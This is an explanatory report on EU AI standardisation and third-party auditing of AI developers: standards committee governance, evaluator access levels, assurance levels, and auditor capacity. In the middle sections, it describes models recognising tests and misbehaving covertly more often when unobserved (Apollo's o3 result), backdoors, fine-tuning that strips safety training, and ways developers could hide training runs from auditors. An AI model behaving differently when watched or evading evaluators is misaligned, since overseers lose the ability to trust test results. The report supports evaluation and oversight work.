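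The Commission disputed the claim of dominance. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, run by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public cannot open the platform that holds the results, and "independent" could describe a consultant whose main client is Larkmoor. The Commission admitted that it has no official data on affiliations because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot confirm either account.

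A headcount would not settle the matter anyway. Larkmoor can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a small charity may manage to comment on one draft. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent groups with less money. These average annual grants cover standards work in every field, not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
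|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the group that drafts the quality and risk standards |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

These groups have some influence, since one of them leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. But the Commission's own evaluation of the system found that slow procedures and the cost of taking part still hold such organisations back. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026) called for stronger representation of small firms. Even reading the documents can cost money. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, the draft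 of EN 18286 sells from €149.80, an expense that Larkmoor wouldn't notice but a charity following several drafts would.

CEN and CENELEC replied that their process is open at the stage that matters, the public enquiry. Anyone can then comment on a finished draft through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote afterwards. CEN and CENELEC also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. However, their rules keep working documents internal, and participants may not reveal who said what in a meeting without consent.

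Seeking consensus gives minorities some protection, because a union or consumer group can slow a draft by objecting. Companies can do the same, and Just Security points out that they have an incentive to keep requirements loose. Vague wording is also often the easiest to agree on.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to hold the committee to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to let company engineers take part, but not to keep their employers' names secret, because the committee could publish every affiliation without excluding anyone.

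The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage standards bodies to be more open.

### Are committees settling questions of rights?

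In its exchange with the European Commission (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory argued that harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety and that the AI standards were the first to address fundamental rights explicitly. Deciding how many innocent people a fraud detector should be allowed to accuse is much harder than testing at what temperature a kettle becomes dangerous.

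Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to screen 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At one setting, the system catches 900 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5,000 honest claimants. At a stricter setting, it catches 600 and wrongly flags 1,000. A statistician can measure all four numbers, but choosing between the settings is a political judgment about how many false accusations to accept for each additional fraud detected.

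According to Just Security, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, disproportionately parents with immigrant backgrounds. The article argues that there was no published standard for error rates or human review that could have forced an earlier correction. A standard might have helped, although an agency determined to ignore complaints could presumably have ignored a standard too.

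JTC 21, a private committee, makes the political choice itself if it sets a maximum error rate, and leaves that choice to providers if it tells them to set and document their own. The Commission's checklist does not resolve this. It requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices but also to avoid interpreting the law, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify an "appropriate" level of accuracy without interpreting the word. The Act also requires effective human oversight, and Just Security notes that the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee, so someone has to decide whether to give up some accuracy or some oversight.

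Defenders of the system can reply that no parliament could set error rates for every use of AI, and that elected institutions keep a veto. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But somebody must first notice the problem in a long technical document, and a formal objection comes after companies have started to rely on the standard.

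It would be better for the committee to define how to measure a false-positive rate and for a public authority to set the limit. US employment law has used a similar approach, in which federal agencies chose the threshold. Their 1978 guidelines explain how to compare the pass rates of different groups in hiring tests. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a group may be suffering discrimination if its selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Just Security notes that the guidelines were written for pencil-and-paper tests and fit AI tools imperfectly.

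### Two court rulings and their limits

The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice treated harmonised standards as more than private documents. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned crushed rock that swelled beneath a Dublin building. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the *Official Journal* forms part of EU law, so the Court could interpret the standard for construction aggregates. It also pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

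This duty is directly relevant to whether the Commission remains answerable for the work it delegates. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. When the Ombudsman asked how that fitted the ruling, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the results, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies.

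In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission wanted to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. Once the Commission cites EN 18286, it should therefore have to provide a copy on request.

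The Commission reads the judgment narrowly, arguing that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law and that it must refuse to release them if disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. As things stand, a claimant wrongly flagged for fraud could read the finished standard but might never find out who proposed the permitted error rate.

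Free access could also reduce the income that standards bodies earn from selling documents, and someone else would then have to pay for writing the standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards and their uncertain legal status among the reasons for the reform proposed in October.

### Why a certified company can still sell an unsafe product

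Some standards set requirements for an organisation's procedures, and others set a limit that a product must meet. ISO/IEC 42001, a procedural standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It does not set a maximum error rate for any system.

Suppose Larkmoor sells a tool that sorts job applications. In tests on equally qualified candidates, it shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women, so women succeed at 60% of the men's rate. Larkmoor's written policy accepts anything above 50%. Its staff ran the test on schedule and recorded the result, and a manager approved the release. An auditor checking against ISO/IEC 42001 might criticise the policy, but the standard sets no figure that would require the auditor to fail the company. The tool falls well short of the 80% threshold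 in the four-fifths rule.

A certificate for a management system can mislead buyers in other ways. It may cover only part of a company, and auditors usually examine a sample of the company's work, which may not include the hiring tool. Larkmoor may also change the tool after the audit. A hospital group can learn something from the certificate about how Larkmoor is organised, but very little about how the tool will treat the group's applicants.

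The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the quality management standard for Article 17 of the AI Act. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, which can include a lawsuit or a lost customer. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights.

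EN 18286 is also a management-system standard, but Adam Leon Smith explains that "quality" in it means compliance with the whole Act. An auditor could therefore ask whether Larkmoor's tool meets the Act's accuracy requirement. But until JTC 21 finishes its standards on subjects such as accuracy and risk management, the auditor will have few figures other than Larkmoor's own to compare the tool with.

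Auditors still need to check procedures. Manheim and colleagues point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that nobody can detect in the finished model, which is one reason they want auditors to examine the whole development process, as regulators do for medicines and nuclear power. Fixed limits also miss new dangers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-3.5 did not cover uses like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that used language models to carry out multi-step plans. A procedure that makes developers look for new uses after release is more likely to catch such a change than a pass mark set two years earlier.

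An auditor of the hiring tool would need both kinds of standard. The auditor would use a limit set by someone other than Larkmoor to judge whether the measured gap is acceptable, and the procedural checks to judge whether Larkmoor measured the gap honestly and on the version it sells.

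## What must an outside evaluator be able to see?

An auditor checking whether Larkmoor measured its hiring tool honestly needs the test records, while an evaluator checking whether a model can break into networks needs the model itself. Developers have mostly let outsiders send questions to a model for a short time and read some documents about it, which is enough to find obvious dangers but not to rule out hidden ones.

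### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument that most later proposals build on. It takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a developer built and uses a system.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. Gradients measure how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples.

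| Access | What the evaluator gets | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | The model refuses these 500 requests | The model has no dangerous ability that the tests missed |
| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as the probability of each possible next word | A particular dangerous answer is very unlikely | Safety training removed an ability instead of hiding it |
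| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | The model resists the strongest known attacks | Managers read the test results before release |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and deployment details | The developer ran the tests it reported | The model behaves as the documents describe |

Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but they can't rule out failures because nobody can try every input. Suppose Larkmoor's model usually refuses to help with a break-in but gives usable instructions once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Even then, the evaluator has tried only one wording. An outside evaluator also can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, which someone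 who stole the weights could leave out.

An evaluator with grey-box access may not have to wait for the model to produce a rare dangerous reply. If the interface reports the probability of each possible next word, the evaluator can calculate how likely a specific reply is. That probability doesn't cover other wordings the model could use to give the same help.

White-box access helps an evaluator tell whether an ability is gone or merely hidden. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If Larkmoor says its model contains no knowledge about attacking power stations, an evaluator can fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the knowledge comes back. Gradients also speed up the search for weaknesses and can lead to prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely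 to try.

It is harder to show that a model lacks a bad tendency, such as flattering its users' political views, than to show that it has one. An evaluator who can only query the model can only collect conversations in which it didn't flatter the user. Casper and colleagues suggest that an evaluator with white-box access can check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model can hardly tailor its answers to those politics. Finding no trace is better evidence but not proof, because the evaluator's tools may miss it.

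Even with full access to a model, an evaluator cannot see how Larkmoor made it or who approved it. That requires outside-the-box access, which also helps the evaluator choose what to test. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. But documents are a poor substitute for testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they describe the intended design and not necessarily how the system works in operation.

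*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query a system without seeing its internals. Queries give direct evidence of how the system behaves, work on a model of any design and expose fewer secrets. The paper leaves open which audits need more access. A regulator comparing five developers' refusal rates probably needs only queries, but one assessing what a thief could do with a stolen model needs white-box tests.

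### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading private models relied on queries and short published summaries. Some evaluators can now also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

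*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) described this progress but found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a model whose weights were private. The paper relied on public information, so some confidential arrangements may have gone further.

The case for deeper access has become stronger. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model may therefore behave better for an evaluator than for a customer, which weakens the main argument for black-box tests.

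Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI that measured this effect. When the researchers removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it might be in a test, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary query access does not allow.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. It also wants developers to give outsiders the same kinds of access as their own testers, unless a developer can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo Research would benefit from such a rule, and the calls for deeper access come from overlapping groups of people. Stephen Casper, for instance, also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper by Charnock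 and colleagues. The o3 result is still good evidence that testing a model only through queries can make it look safer than it is.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are hiding a serious violation, and auditors examine all 1,000 without ever accusing an innocent one. The table compares audits that catch 20% of the violators with audits that catch 80%.

| | Audits catch 20% | Audits catch 80% |
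|---|---|---|
| Violators caught | 20 | 80 |
| Violators with a clean report | 80 | 20 |
| Innocent developers with a clean report | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that a developer with a clean report is a violator | 80 in 980, about 8% | 20 in 920, about 2% |

Before the audit, a hospital group choosing a supplier should put the chance of a violation at 10%. A clean report from the weaker audit lowers it only to about 8%, so the group has learned very little. The stronger audit lowers it to about 2%. If p is the share of developers in violation and d is the share of violators that audits catch, the general formula is:

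chance of a violation after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A second weak audit would not help much. If each auditor catches 20% of violators and their mistakes are unrelated, 64 of the 100 violators pass both audits, and the chance of a violation after two clean reports is still about 7%. If Larkmoor withholds the same logs from both auditors, the second audit may add nothing. Deeper access is more useful because it can reveal violations that both auditors would otherwise miss.

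False alarms would make accusations much less reliable but would change the value of a clean report only slightly. If the weaker audits wrongly accused 5% of innocent developers, they would produce 45 false accusations and only 20 correct ones. The real figures for AI developers are unknown, so auditors have good reason to state in their reports exactly what they could examine.

### Four levels of assurance

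The table describes the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of one system, including chains of thought; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
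| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, the training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
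| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that Larkmoor's model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would not know if Larkmoor had a more capable model for internal use. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of Larkmoor's tests. It could discover that the company had published only the favourable results, but could still miss an undisclosed training run.

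An AAL-3 auditor would probably find a large undisclosed run by accounting for Larkmoor's computing power, but a company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might still hide one. AAL-4 is for cases where even that possibility is unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with AI safety rules.

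They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The Illinois right to "all materials reasonably necessary" could support an AAL-2 audit, but probably only if that right covers the model as well as the paperwork.

### Why the two highest levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if developers and funders invested heavily, but were unsure of both dates.

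The hardest problem is that an auditor can examine everything Larkmoor provides and still not know what it left out. Computing records help because training a large model requires many chips. Suppose Larkmoor owns 10,000 AI chips, which together can supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and its records account for 80 million. The remaining 7.6 million may be idle time, but if a dangerous model takes 5 million to train, the auditor can't rule out that Larkmoor trained one. The auditor must also be sure that Larkmoor hasn't rented more chips.

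Computing records would not reveal an employee who carried the weights out of the building on a USB stick, so Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers and using cryptographic methods to show how a developer trained a model.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would prove Larkmoor honest are often the ones it most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution because they let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but they still require too much computation to be practical at scale.

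High assurance also has to last after the auditor's visit, but Larkmoor could switch off a safeguard in seconds. US regulators of nuclear plants and the largest banks address this problem by stationing inspectors on site, and AI auditors could do the same. They could also install one-way data links that send a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre.

### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU?

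The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) and match them to the three standards the code mentions. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
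| AL1 | Queries, chains of thought, versions without refusal training, and the ability to turn safety filters off | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, the design and performance of its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests and configures the model for use | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
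| AL3 | Activations, gradients and direct access to the safety filters | Details of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

These levels describe what access a developer gives an evaluator, whereas the AALs describe how confident an auditor can be about a whole company. An evaluator with AL3 access to one Larkmoor model could learn a great deal about that model but nothing about the others. More of one kind of access also doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. Full details of the training data won't make a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) easy to find through queries, and an evaluator who has only a week cannot make much use of thousands of pages.

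Researchers also define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. If evaluators report only that they had "grey-box" access, readers may not be able to tell whether they could fine-tune the model. Listing what the evaluators could do would be clearer.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 access today with existing safeguards. They place access to activations in AL3, which they consider beyond the state of the art, because outside evaluators have not yet used activations on closed models. Apollo Research wants the EU to treat this access as part of the state of the art for tests of whether humans could lose control of a model, and points out that developers' own staff already use it.

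Apollo Research has the better argument. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which should include what developers do internally. If the standard depended on the access developers already give outsiders, developers could keep it low by giving little access.

### Short tests and expiring results

Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days is adequate for most tests. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat any that went wrong. They may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they have no time to check a surprising result.

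Rate limits, which cap how many queries an evaluator can send, further restrict what an evaluator can test in a short access window. If an evaluator wants to try 20 requests 3,000 times each and Larkmoor allows 5,000 queries a day, the test takes 12 days. Access to word probabilities could shorten the test because the evaluator would need fewer samples.

Larkmoor may also keep changing the model during the test, so the version it releases differs from the one the evaluator tested. A longer window gives the evaluator more time but allows for more of these changes. The evaluator could repeat the most important tests on the final version, if Larkmoor finishes it early enough.

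Changes after release are harder to notice. Larkmoor can leave the weights and the product name alone and still make the product more dangerous by connecting it to a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some customers' questions to a different model. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that customers are getting the audited model. Brundage and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet know the limits of this method and have hardly studied whether it can detect changes to filters or standing instructions.

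An audit's conclusion may go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, once or twice a year. A release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automatic monitoring would cover day-to-day changes.

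There is no agreement yet on which changes are material. If Larkmoor updates its model every two weeks and every update cancels the certificate, a four-week audit is out of date before it ends. If Larkmoor decides which updates matter, it can keep its certificate valid indefinitely. The auditor and the developer would do better to agree in advance on which changes count as material, such as a new tool, a weaker filter or a set amount of further training.

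### Can developers open up without giving away their secrets?

The Frontier Model Forum says developers should give assessors only the information necessary and should protect model weights and training data. It also expects assessors to show they can keep information confidential before they receive it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on discussions with 39 experts. It identifies seven security risks, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after a test has ended. According to the paper, the lack of shared security standards leads developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

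Theft of the weights would be especially serious because the thief could run the model without Larkmoor's filters or monitoring. But evaluators rarely need a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would let them run any test while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. It would allow every white-box technique the paper lists except copying the weights. They acknowledge that making such an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure is an unsolved problem, partly because some outputs could help an evaluator reconstruct the weights. Developers would need a way to object to particular requests, and somebody would have to settle the disputes.

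Trade secrets are harder to protect because people remember what they have read. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass on know-how. A model's word probabilities can also reveal details of its design.

On-site review reduces these risks, and other fields have long used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may study confidential files in a secure "clean room" and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Larkmoor could show its training methods to two named auditors, who would share only their conclusions with the rest of the team. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, since rivals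 regularly try to hire them.

Some information is dangerous in itself. Transcripts of a biology test may contain details about pathogens, and a list of successful attacks on Larkmoor's filters would be useful to criminals. Larkmoor can limit each auditor to the files they need, use accounts that expire automatically and record which files they open. Charnock and colleagues suggest reserving the most sensitive reports for evaluators with strong security. That is reasonable, but it may exclude small evaluators that cannot afford it.

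Evaluators also need to keep their private test questions secret. If Larkmoor can see the questions, it can train the model on them and make the next result meaningless. A secure room of Larkmoor's own computers is therefore a bad place for a private test unless the evaluators can stop the company from watching. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that can keep each side's data hidden from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials have so far involved only small models outside commercial use.

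Outsiders also need a reason to trust a report with missing passages. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text, while the public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If a report is redacted, the auditor could attest that the redactions are reasonable and conceal nothing that would change the conclusion. That attestation would be more credible than the developer's own justification, which Illinois requires.

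Larkmoor might still refuse to show a log that the auditor considers essential. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle such disputes quickly. They say that if the company has no adequate reason for refusing, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. Even if Larkmoor has a good reason, the auditor should tell readers which claims it could not check without the log.

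## Who is competent to audit AI developers, and are there enough of them?

Auditors need the expertise to understand what they are given access to. A full audit of a frontier developer requires at least five kinds of skill, and no common type of organisation has all of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. That is enough people for narrow checks on a few companies, but probably not for thorough yearly audits of every leading developer.

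### The skills and who has them

| Skill | Example at Larkmoor | Who has it | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Designing and running practice break-ins | Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government institutes, university groups | Experience of auditing a whole company |
| Security | Checking whether a thief could copy the weights | Penetration testers and security certifiers | Knowledge of attacks specific to AI |
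| Hazard knowledge | Judging whether an answer would really help someone make a pathogen | Specialists such as SecureBio, government scientists | Staff to cover many hazards |
| Organisational review | Finding out whether the safety chief can stop a release | Accounting and certification firms | Understanding of how models fail |
| Evidence and reporting | Sampling records and signing a conclusion | Accounting and certification firms | The same |

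*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a paper from Fathom, which promotes independent AI assurance, describes one community that knows how to gather evidence and take responsibility for a written opinion, and another that knows how AI systems fail. The two have not yet learned enough from each other. At Larkmoor, an accountant might confirm that staff ran all 200 practice break-ins without noticing that the break-ins were too easy. A machine-learning researcher would notice, but might take a manager's word about who approved the release.

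Evaluators often have to design tests as well as run them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about an automotive client that worried its AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so the evaluators had to design a test. AI agents are even harder to test because they can encounter so many different situations. Shea Brown, who heads the audit firm BABL AI, said that an outside auditor may have to test an agent's components one by one and infer that the whole agent is probably safe.

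Security auditing is a mature business, and some leading developers already pay for it. But Brundage and colleagues found much less expertise in protecting model weights and in attacks unique to machine learning. Evaluators also need their own security staff, even when their audits aren't about security, because a small evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

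Governments also look outside government for expertise on hazards. In October 2026, Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the US government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Auditors' least developed skill is judging a developer as an organisation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The Illinois audits will come close to this when they examine a developer's internal controls.

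Firms could combine these skills through subcontracting or consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The Illinois law is compatible with this, since it allows an auditor to have experience of contracting experts instead of employing them. One firm would still have to take responsibility for the whole audit. Otherwise, the model tester and the security firm might each assume that the other had examined Larkmoor's filter.

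A narrower audit needs fewer skills. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers reviews limited to checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. It covers six design questions: who conducts the review, what sources they use, how they assess compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review happens. For each question, it weighs several options and suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches.

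An accounting firm could check dates to see whether Larkmoor had followed a rule to "test before release", but checking a rule to "test rigorously" would require someone who can tell a rigorous test from a weak one. Safety frameworks contain many rules that call for this kind of judgment, so an accounting firm working alone could verify only part of a framework.

### Staff and budgets

The main evaluators have grown or gained funding since Brundage and colleagues made their estimates.

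| Organisation | Estimate in January 2026 | Later staff figures | Later budget figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 21–50 staff | At least 32 | $8.2 million spent in one past year |
| Apollo Research | 15–20 staff | 36 | Not available |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | An additional £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| US CAISI | Far fewer resources than the UK institute | Not available | $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027 |

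The staff count for METR covers the 25 technical and 7 operations staff listed on its website, but not its leaders or policy staff. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. Its spending figure comes from Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a listing of charity finances. The staff count for Apollo Research includes people who build its commercial product.

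DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, reports that the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces new money for the institute but does not specify how many years it must last.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has much less money. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) lists a budget of $11 million and a request for $28 million, which Congress had not approved when they presented the update in June. The think tank IFP includes a government loan and puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million. It estimates that even a limited version of the centre needs $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million,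 according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

More money would not solve all of the US AI safety centre's problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Private auditors would find it harder to learn from a government tester that does not publish.

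### How much work do the new rules create?

Who is competent to audit AI developers, and whether there are enough of them, depends mostly on what counts as an audit. In September 2026, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over three days. In a separate pilot with OpenAI, Apollo used six evaluators for four months to examine training, testing and internal use.

If all six worked full time, the pilot took two person-years. Repeating it every year at the six companies in the White House accord would take 12 full-time people, a third of Apollo's staff. Apollo specialises in studying scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. If each of the five skills in the first table needed as much work, the total would be 60 full-time people. By the counts above, METR and Apollo have 68 staff, excluding METR's leaders and policy staff but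 including some people who work in operations or on Apollo's product.

If each test takes three days, a handful of evaluators could serve all six companies. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law sets a minimum amount of work, so a shortage of auditors is likely to make audits less thorough rather than prevent them from happening.

A small team can study one subject in depth. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a single assessment published in May covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and used their most capable internal models. Its subject was whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It did not cover weapons risks or each company's compliance with its own framework.

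Developers have far more money than the people who check them. Even a company that barely meets the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue takes in about 60 times what METR spent. This can distort results, because a tester with little computing power may fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The UK AI Security Institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones risk understating what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

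A $1 million audit would take only 0.2% of that company's revenue, so developers can afford audits. Finding people to do them is harder. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that hiring is the central constraint on METR's work and that rising pay at AI companies makes recruitment more expensive.

### What nine other audit regimes suggest about government capacity

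*Public vs Private Bodies* recommends that governments take part in the deepest model tests and also estimates how many staff they would need. It compares nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU:

- aircraft safety;
- medical software;
- radio devices;
- company accounts;
- financial securities;
- large online platforms;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at defence contractors and in the power grid.

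The study rates each industry as low, medium or high on several factors, using rough proxies such as the largest firms' market shares for market concentration and auditors' salaries for the rarity of their skills. It then looks at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves where an accident could harm many outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checks are expensive and the information is sensitive. They also do more where a few firms dominate the market. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises them. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps.

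The study derives a procedure for deciding who should audit. The first step is to decide whether an audit is critical enough to need a public body or an auditor appointed by one. The second is to identify who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. The last is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

To estimate staffing, the study takes the number of public employees who work on each type of audit and adjusts it to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion.

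| Audit regime | Public staff | Adjusted to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

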